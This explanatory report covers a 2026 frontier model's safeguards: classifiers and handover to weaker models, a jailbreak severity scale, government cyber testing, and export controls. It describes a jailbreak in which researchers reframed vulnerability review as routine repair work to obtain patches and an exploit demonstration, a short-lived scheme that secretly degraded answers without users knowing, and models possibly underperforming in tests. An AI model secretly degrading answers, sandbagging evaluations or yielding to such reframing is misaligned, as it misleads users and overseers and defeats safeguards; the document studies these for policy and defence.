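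Suppose a hospital engineer wants to convince managers that an old patient-records server is unsafe, and asks Fable 5 to write an exploit for it.

1. A classifier examines the request. It can also examine what Fable 5 writes, in case a harmless-looking question leads to a dangerous answer.
2. The classifier judges whether the request falls within a restricted area: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities by distillation.
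3. An exploit counts as restricted, so the classifier stops Fable 5 from answering.
4. The system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, and tells the engineer that it has done so.
5. Opus 4.8 replies as well as it can. It has safeguards of its own, so the engineer may get general advice about the server and no exploit.
6. Anthropic keeps the exchange for 30 days, so that its staff can look for attacks spread over many requests.

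The handover makes a false alarm less disruptive, because a reply from Opus 4.8 is usually much more useful than a refusal. According to Anthropic, handovers happened in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch.

In cybersecurity the classifier has to distinguish four kinds of request, which Anthropic described in detail after the launch:

| Kind of request | Examples | Fable 5's classifier |
|---|---|---|
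| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Blocks |
| High-risk dual use | Building exploits, authorised test attacks, finding flaws that other available models miss | Blocks, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning public systems | Allows many, blocks a large share |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allows, apart from mistakes |

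The hospital engineer's request is in the second row. A criminal could send the same words, and the classifier cannot detect who is typing or whether the hospital has agreed to the test.

Anthropic paid outsiders to look for jailbreaks before the launch. In more than 1,000 hours, bug bounty participants found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Another tester sent single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test, and Anthropic says that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect an attacker before much harm occurs.

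### The safety margin

A classifier can mistakenly let a harmful request through or block a harmless one. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to allow only requests that look clearly safe, so they block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this extra range of blocked requests the safety margin.

Suppose users send a million requests, of which 100 are harmful and 999,900 are harmless.

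| | Ordinary filter | Stricter filter |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 99% | 99.9% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 5% |
| Harmful requests missed | 1 | 0.1 on average |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,999 | 49,995 |

The stricter filter stops 0.9 more harmful requests on average and blocks 39,996 more harmless ones, or about 44,000 for each additional harmful request it stops. Even with the ordinary filter, only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful, because harmful requests are rare.

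Whether the stricter filter is worth it depends on how much harm a missed request could cause. Blocking 44,000 people to prevent one defaced website seems absurd, but blocking them to prevent a blackout or an epidemic seems reasonable, especially when they still get an answer from a weaker model.

The stricter filter is also more useful against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the ordinary filter, which catches 99% of harmful requests, and about a 10% chance against the stricter one. These figures are only illustrative, because real attempts are not independent. Attackers learn from failures, and Anthropic can ban accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier.

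The safety margin mostly affects people whose legitimate work resembles an attack, such as penetration testers, whom companies hire to break into their systems, and researchers who look for flaws and report them. Someone writing a wedding speech won't notice it. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, acknowledged that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Apple and JPMorganChase could use Mythos instead, but a two-person security firm or the hospital engineer got the weaker model, even though small organisations can least afford to hire experts to make up the difference.

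Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software flaws that it was supposed to leave alone, which prompted the government's June order against both models. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so the restrictions now also affect programmers who have never worked in security.

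### A scale for judging jailbreaks

Developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Many do little damage, such as minor ones that get through requests the classifier was blocking only as a precaution. Anthropic puts all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this group. A narrow harmful jailbreak is less serious than a universal one because it unlocks only one dangerous behaviour.

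With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, Anthropic drafted a scale for cyber jailbreaks. It has four parts:

| Part | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | Expert-level results that could do severe harm |
| Breadth | On how many targets or types of attack does it work? | One vulnerability | Many |
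| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works at the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get hold of the technique? | Months of specialist work | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Assessors cannot lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow, unreliable technique exposed an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

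Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability from December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it then, and assuming no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced only this finding would score zero.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed judging dangerous capabilities in general by the same comparison with existing alternatives. The comparison is a sensible way to decide which jailbreak to fix first, but a poor measure of how much danger the public is in. If a rival released a model that wrote similar exploits for anyone who asked, a jailbreak of Fable 5 would drop to a lower level even though attackers had become more dangerous. The capability score also gives more weight to helping experts than to helping novices, so the scale might underrate a jailbreak that let thousands of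 novices carry out ordinary attacks.

Anthropic opened a channel where anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. People who submit one can also report it to other affected companies. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls this more transparent than usual, but notes that Anthropic does not pay for reports and that the channel excludes jailbreaks for biological and other weapons.

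### Later changes to the safeguards

Fable 5's biology safeguards were the broadest at launch because Anthropic was no longer sure that blocking a short list of weapons questions was enough. In one test, Mythos-class models with no training for the task did better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same predictive skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic still judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for helping to create new kinds of biological weapon, though much less clearly than earlier models had.

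For the August update, which sent far fewer health questions to a weaker model, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier blocks. It described harmless uses in much more detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Part of the safety margin had therefore come from imprecise rules, and Anthropic could remove that part without accepting more risk from the research it meant to block. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

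For those subjects, Anthropic relies on checking who the user is. With the next version, Fable 5.1, it set up a Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and enrolled the first participants, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Professionals in the programme get Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research. A better classifier could not replace this check, because someone developing a live vaccine has to grow the pathogen it protects against and may ask exactly the same questions as an attacker.

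Anthropic also loosened the cyber safeguards, although the underlying model had stronger cyber capabilities than any it had previously released. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code but still not to write exploits, and Anthropic expected about 60% fewer interventions per session in its coding tool. The hospital engineer could now ask Fable to find the server's flaws, but would still need approval to get an exploit.

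Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same division in the current generation, in which Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are one model but only vetted organisations can use Mythos.

### Criticisms and replies

Anthropic, a private company, decided who could defend themselves with the best available tool. Organisations spent two months lobbying it for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios, and in June the company still had no date for a formal application process. Its choice of partners is defensible, because a repair to Linux or Windows protects everyone who runs it. But firms outside the project had no published criteria to meet and nobody to appeal to.

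Anthropic has accepted part of this. In April it suggested that an independent body might be a better long-term home for such work, and it consulted the US government about whom to admit. In June it extended the project to about 150 more organisations, according to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In October it opened a verification programme through which security teams can apply for three levels of access, but Anthropic still runs the programme. Access has also remained uneven despite the government's involvement. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use it, so foreign hospitals and power companies had to wait.

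The original system card for Fable 5 also described a fourth restricted area, work on building frontier AI models. Anthropic feared speeding up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. In this area, Fable 5 would keep answering instead of handing over to another model, but changes to the user's prompt or to the model's internal workings would make its answers worse without the user knowing. Willison (2026) quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

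Researchers objected to the hidden limits within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Nathan Lambert called it appalling to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the limits strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Anthropic apologised, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and replaced the hidden limits with the usual visible handover.

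Keeping the safeguard secret makes it harder to evade, because a visible block helps an attacker work out what to try differently. But a scientist who unknowingly gets a degraded answer may publish a wrong result or abandon a good idea, and users cannot report false alarms they cannot see. Another critic, Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while keeping others from doing so, and his objection still applies to the visible version. A safeguard that also protects the company's commercial lead is a good candidate for outside review.

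Finally, unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Mythos, which is protected mainly by vetting who can use it. Anthropic monitored partners' use of Mythos Preview but chose not to block anything, so that defenders could work without interruption. Anyone who got in through a partner's account would not have been blocked either, until somebody noticed.

Since August, Anthropic has reduced this danger by giving more defenders Mythos's output without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a list of flaws or a suggested patch. Customers cannot ask these products for an exploit, and a stolen login is much less useful to a thief than one that gives direct access. Some risk remains because an attacker can sometimes use a patch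 to work out how to break into machines that don't yet have it.

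## Voluntary government testing under the June 2026 executive order

Anthropic decided by itself how dangerous Mythos Preview was and who could use it. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced that decision, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks, but does not require, developers of similar models to let the government help with both judgements.

### What the order says

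The order's testing provisions cover only the danger of hacking. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber skills and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spy agency, decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model in development was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" to use it early.

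The government would have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer released it to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model well before the public does, but the order doesn't set a minimum time between the two releases, so a developer could give it to a few banks one day and to everyone the next.

Early access is meant to help defenders. The order tells agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. The hospital engineer whose request Fable 5 passed to a weaker model might eventually get Mythos this way. The order also creates a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

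The order selects models by measured skill rather than training computation. Skill is a better indicator of danger, but a developer cannot calculate it before training and, because the threshold is secret, must ask the government whether a model meets it. The order would cover Heron, whose dangerous skill is in virology, only if it was also exceptionally good at hacking.

A separate clause states that nothing in this part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model, so a model that crosses the threshold triggers only a request for access. The order lists no safeguards that a covered model must have and sets no penalty for releasing one without review. It also provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this leaves it unclear how agencies will pay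 for tasks such as the clearinghouse.

### How Trump shelved and revived it

In spring 2026, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a plan that an early, unsigned draft of the order would have made mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Some officials publicly compared the idea to the Food and Drug Administration's role in deciding whether a medicine can be sold.

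By May the draft called for a voluntary review of up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May and had invited AI executives to the ceremony. Lennett (2026) recounts in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks lobbied against it overnight, and Trump cancelled the event. Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft as something "doomers" wanted. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

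Twelve days later the president signed a nearly identical text. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) compares it with a draft that leaked on 22 May and finds few differences, mainly that the review period fell from 90 days to 30. Both versions ruled out licensing, so the lobbying mostly reduced the time testers had for review.

### An unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. It would not say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The order requires secrecy for the benchmark but not for the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

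Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of the framework's contents, based on accounts from people briefed at White House meetings on 4 August. The framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. The government would keep submitted models in high-security environments, restrict staff access and log everyone who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they planned to release. That makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix anything the testers find.

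The framework excludes open-weight models. This is an odd gap, because nobody can recall published weights after a bad test result. An American framework could not have compelled the leading Chinese developers to submit their models, but it could have asked American companies to submit their open-weight models.

Reports differ on what the companies promised. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (Campus Technology, 2026) reports that the White House announced no agreements. Both could be true, since a company may accept a voluntary arrangement without signing anything.

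The administration then turned to self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies promised internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). At a later meeting with officials, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, and committees of their boards will aim to review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking, but the companies hire the auditors. Sanger notes in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (2026) that President Biden secured similar promises in 2023. Ben Buchanan, who helped draft those promises, says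 the Biden team already knew that pledges would not be enough.

### The testing centre

The government already had a body for testing frontier models. Biden's 2023 executive order created the AI Safety Institute inside the Commerce Department, and the institute agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI on access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. In May 2026 CAISI made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. ABC Color's *EE.UU. acuerda con Google, Microsoft y xAI revisar sus modelos de IA* (2026) suggests that Mythos was a decisive factor in the administration's move away from a hands-off approach.

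CAISI has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, who argued in a 2023 essay that companies' own policies could not replace regulation, but it lacks money and political support. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned within months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in since. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's 2026 total at about $15 million, including a loan, and reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

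According to Transformer, the companies' reports on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered and none from CAISI. CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the government took it offline, but with little effect on that decision. A bill in the House would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its role into law, which would at least make CAISI harder for a president to sideline.

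In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cites unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, arguing that its research helps American developers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In November the Associated Press reported that CAISI had not resumed publishing its research and that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. By then its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

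The halt was not complete. In July, CAISI's website carried a joint British and American report on a Chinese model, and in October Scale AI released a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. But because the framework is secret and reports on American models have stopped, outsiders have little way of knowing which models the government has reviewed under the order, or what it found, unless a developer tells them.

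### How a government evaluation works

The July report on Kimi K3 is a good example of the method. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. A week after the release, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) described how well the model could hack.

UK AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty to measure particular skills, including reverse engineering and breaking cryptography. It uses cyber ranges to test whether a model can combine those skills into a complete attack. GPT-5.5 had an average pass rate of 71.4% on the expert-level narrow tasks, and Mythos Preview had 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

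Kimi K3 was tested on ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, contains 41 recent vulnerabilities in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It gives credit for progress, from reproducing a crash to the most serious result, running any code the attacker likes. The Last Ones is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

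The testers compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking in June, and with leading American models. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code, while the best models did so on 20 of the 41 vulnerabilities on average. On the range, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The comparison with American models mainly shows how far behind Moonshot was, while the comparison with GLM-5.2 matters most for judging the danger of publishing Kimi K3's weights, because criminals could already download GLM-5.2.

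The testers also have to measure the most a model can do, because a model that refuses to write an exploit may still be able to write one. So they ran the American models with the outer safeguards switched off, which the public cannot do. On the range, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The most capable closed models had done so in six and seven out of ten.

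Kimi K3 did worse on every comparison of skill, but its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack the simulated network. A criminal might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model whose safeguards work.

The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder to attack because the test network, The Last Ones, has no active defenders, does not penalise a model for setting off alarms, and contains a route its designers deliberately included.

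Dangers in chemistry and biology are harder to test in this way, since a model usually needs a person to do the laboratory work. DualChem, the benchmark from Scale AI and CAISI, has 600 questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. About 30 frontier models got roughly half of them right, and the best got about two thirds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Models usually answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. These scores are only indirect evidence of how much a model would help a novice. Measuring that directly would require comparing novices who have the model with novices who don't.

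### Three levels of access

What testers can find also depends on how much of the model they can reach. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, each of which includes the access below it:

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1: black-box | The model's answers and written reasoning; versions without refusal training; the ability to switch classifiers off; basic facts about training | Whether there are obvious dangers. A clean result gives only basic assurance |
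| 2: grey-box | Fine-tuning; the probability the model gives each possible word; the classifiers' responses; the methods of the company's own tests | A more reliable estimate of the most the model can do and of how well its safeguards resist attack |
| 3: white-box | The model's internal activity; full access to the classifiers; details of the training data; the company's complete test reports | The most accurate estimate, including abilities that answers alone do not reveal, and a check on the company's claims |

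If a model would write a crucial word correctly once in a thousand tries, an evaluator who can read only its answers might need thousands of samples to notice. An evaluator with second-level access can look up the word's probability directly. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that safety training has hidden.

Charnock and colleagues recommend the first level for minor updates, the second for significant jumps in ability, and the third for even larger jumps, especially when the decision to release a model depends on the result. They think companies could offer the second level now. As of January 2026, when they wrote, no outside evaluator seemed to have tried white-box access on a closed model. Companies worry that evaluators could steal or leak their methods, or reconstruct parts of the model. Testing on the developer's own premises or servers would reduce that risk.

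Evaluators can do only as much with any of this as time allows. The first two levels call for at least 20 working days and the third for more. In 2025, UK AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The order's 30 days contain about 21 working days, so a full-length review would just meet the minimum for the first two levels, but "up to 30 days" also allows a much shorter review. The order does not specify what kind of "access" it promises. Government laboratories that already protect state secrets may be able to persuade companies to give them more access than a private evaluator would get. However, the Congressional Research Service warns that storing details of many models in federal systems could make those systems a target.

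When a model's weights are published, evaluators get the third level of access to the model itself without needing permission, but so does everyone else. When the British and American teams tested Kimi K3 in July, its weights had not yet been published, and Moonshot's hosting limited which tests they could run. They therefore based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone, and that estimate is less certain than their estimates for other models.

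### Why a failed test is weak evidence

Testing can show that a model is able to carry out an attack but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might succeed with different methods or more time.

Part of the problem is chance. If a model can complete an attack in 1% of its attempts, testers who run it ten times will see no success about 90% of the time. A criminal who runs it 300 times has about a 95% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. Kimi K3 might easily have failed on the range, because a model with a 10% success rate will fail all ten attempts about 35% of the time. Its 0 out of 41 on ExploitBench is stronger evidence, but even if those vulnerabilities were a random sample of similar ones, the result would rule out only success rates above about 7%, at 95% confidence.

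More attempts do not help if testers use the wrong prompts or software tools, and short deadlines make this mistake more likely. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong.

The model can also change after testing. No model had completed UK AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, until the institute tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed it in three of ten attempts. Both versions had the same name, so a regulator that had cleared the earlier one could have missed the improvement. Models may also underperform in tests, deliberately or not.

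The NSA can therefore be much more confident when it decides that a model is covered than when it decides that one is not, and treating a model below the threshold as safe would be a mistake.

### Is a voluntary system good enough?

Voluntary testing has advantages. The administration wrote its framework in two months, far faster than Congress usually passes a law, and can revise it as models improve. Evaluators also need a good deal of help from developers, who have to switch off safeguards and explain how their systems work. If a company expected to lose a licence after a bad result, it would have a reason to help as little as possible.

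The NSA can also compare a model with secret hacking tools and foreign spies' methods that private testers don't know about, which gives it a better baseline than public benchmarks. Semafor's *View* defends the secrecy by arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so a review is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on attack and defence. That is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, but it is less reassuring about the public's protection, because an agency that breaks into foreign computers may care more about using a model than about restricting it.

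The order's obvious weakness is that companies can decline testing or ignore the results. Senator Bernie Sanders said the order does almost nothing to protect Americans. Other critics fear it gives officials too much power. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners against companies it is in conflict with. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using its technology.

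These criticisms are compatible. A company that ignores a written request may still fear what the government will do next, and the export order issued the same month gave it good reason to. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, suggests that laboratories comply because they expect resistance to be worse for them. If so, the system may be more effective than its text implies. But it then depends on the White House's attitude at the time, and a company cannot know in advance which result will prompt the government to act against it.

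Publishing more of the rules would help with this. De Mooy points out that the government has long published the encryption strength and computer speed that trigger export review, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A public list of the hacking abilities that make a model covered could work the same way.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory assess the models, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres have secure facilities and do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation also wants public criteria for trusted partners. Without them, a small utility that gets no access cannot tell whether it failed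 a requirement or was never considered.

Neither change would broaden what the order covers. Even if every company took part and the government carried out the order perfectly, it would have no reason under the order to examine Heron's virology. CAISI can test for such dangers under its separate agreements, but those are also voluntary, and it has far less money than the job needs. Congress could make review mandatory and extend it to biological weapons, but that alone would not provide the staff to run the tests.

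## The export order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. The controls lasted 18 days. The United States had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, as Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

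| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers have got past Fable 5's safeguards |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic takes both models offline |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
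| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved US organisations use Mythos 5; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request |
| 30 June | Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### From release to shutdown

Anthropic had told the government several times that it would release Fable 5 on 9 June, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, then tested the model's safeguards and reported a jailbreak to Anthropic. Jassy mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to speak to Bessent. He told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models,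 not only Anthropic's, as Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI*. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

Accounts of the Friday differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. An official said the administration had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes another official, who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort." Lutnick's letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

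### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a public list of items that companies need a licence to export. It can also send one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for a particular transaction, without public consultation. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

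The rules also cover transfers inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the release counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Permanent residents do not count as foreign nationals under this rule. Suppose the hospital engineer who asked Fable 5 for an exploit is a Canadian working in Ohio on a temporary visa. Under Lutnick's letter, letting the engineer use Fable 5 for any purpose would have been an export to Canada.

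The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality. Blocking foreign internet connections would not have been enough, because a foreign engineer in Ohio would still have had access. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Rozenshtein points out that these included some of the researchers the company might need to fix the problem. The only safe way to comply was to switch the models off for Americans too.

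Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials knew this and used export law to get a ban they had no direct power to impose. That is a guess about motives, but it is plausible because officials had spent the day asking Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows BIS to require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. That second power applies to particular countries, but the licence requirement covered any "foreign person" anywhere in the world, according to the letter's text in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic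 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

A more basic difficulty is that Fable 5's users receive only text, while the model's weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that letting foreigners use software remotely was not an export if they received no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that most members thought BIS had none.

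The government could reply that access to a model amounts to a transfer because it lets a foreign laboratory copy the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. By the same reasoning, a model's answers probably should not count as a deemed export just because a laboratory could use them for distillation.

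Rozenshtein discusses a narrower theory, under which an answer is controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This theory could justify controlling exploits, but it would justify banning every other use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those uses from exploits. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could do this. Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible, while Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Bullock seems closer to right about ordinary users, although a control on the weights would have been much easier to defend.

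Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued, has employees in Canada and argued that the order exceeded the government's authority. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court had little time to consider that argument while the order was in force.

BIS has since claimed more power over remote access to chips, though not to models. A rule it issued in November restricts renting computing power on advanced chips to Chinese companies, which departs from its earlier advice on cloud services, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule deleted the Biden administration's control on model weights. The government had never enforced that control, but it was the only entry on the export list written for AI models.

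### What Amazon's researchers showed

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes the work in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused a direct request to review the code for security problems. When the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work, the model wrote patches. The researchers then turned the patches into scripts for testing them, working by hand in several steps. According to Anthropic, in one case the model also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw.

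Anthropic gave the same tasks to less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could produce the exploit demonstration, even the small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which Fable 5's classifier was blocking as a precaution.

The comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's paper gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The researchers used flaws that weak models could find, so their results could not show whether the same approach would let users draw on Fable 5's greater skill with harder code. A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, as Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’*, so an attacker could read a set of patches as a list of weak points. A better test would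 apply the technique to code whose flaws only Mythos 5 can find.

Moussouris doubts that the technique was a jailbreak, because defenders need a model that can repair code, explain why the repair matters and test it. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Anthropic could hardly use that argument, since it describes Mythos 5 as better at this than any other model. It argued instead that Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using those capabilities, so the dispute was mainly about how well the safeguards worked.

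### The government's reasons

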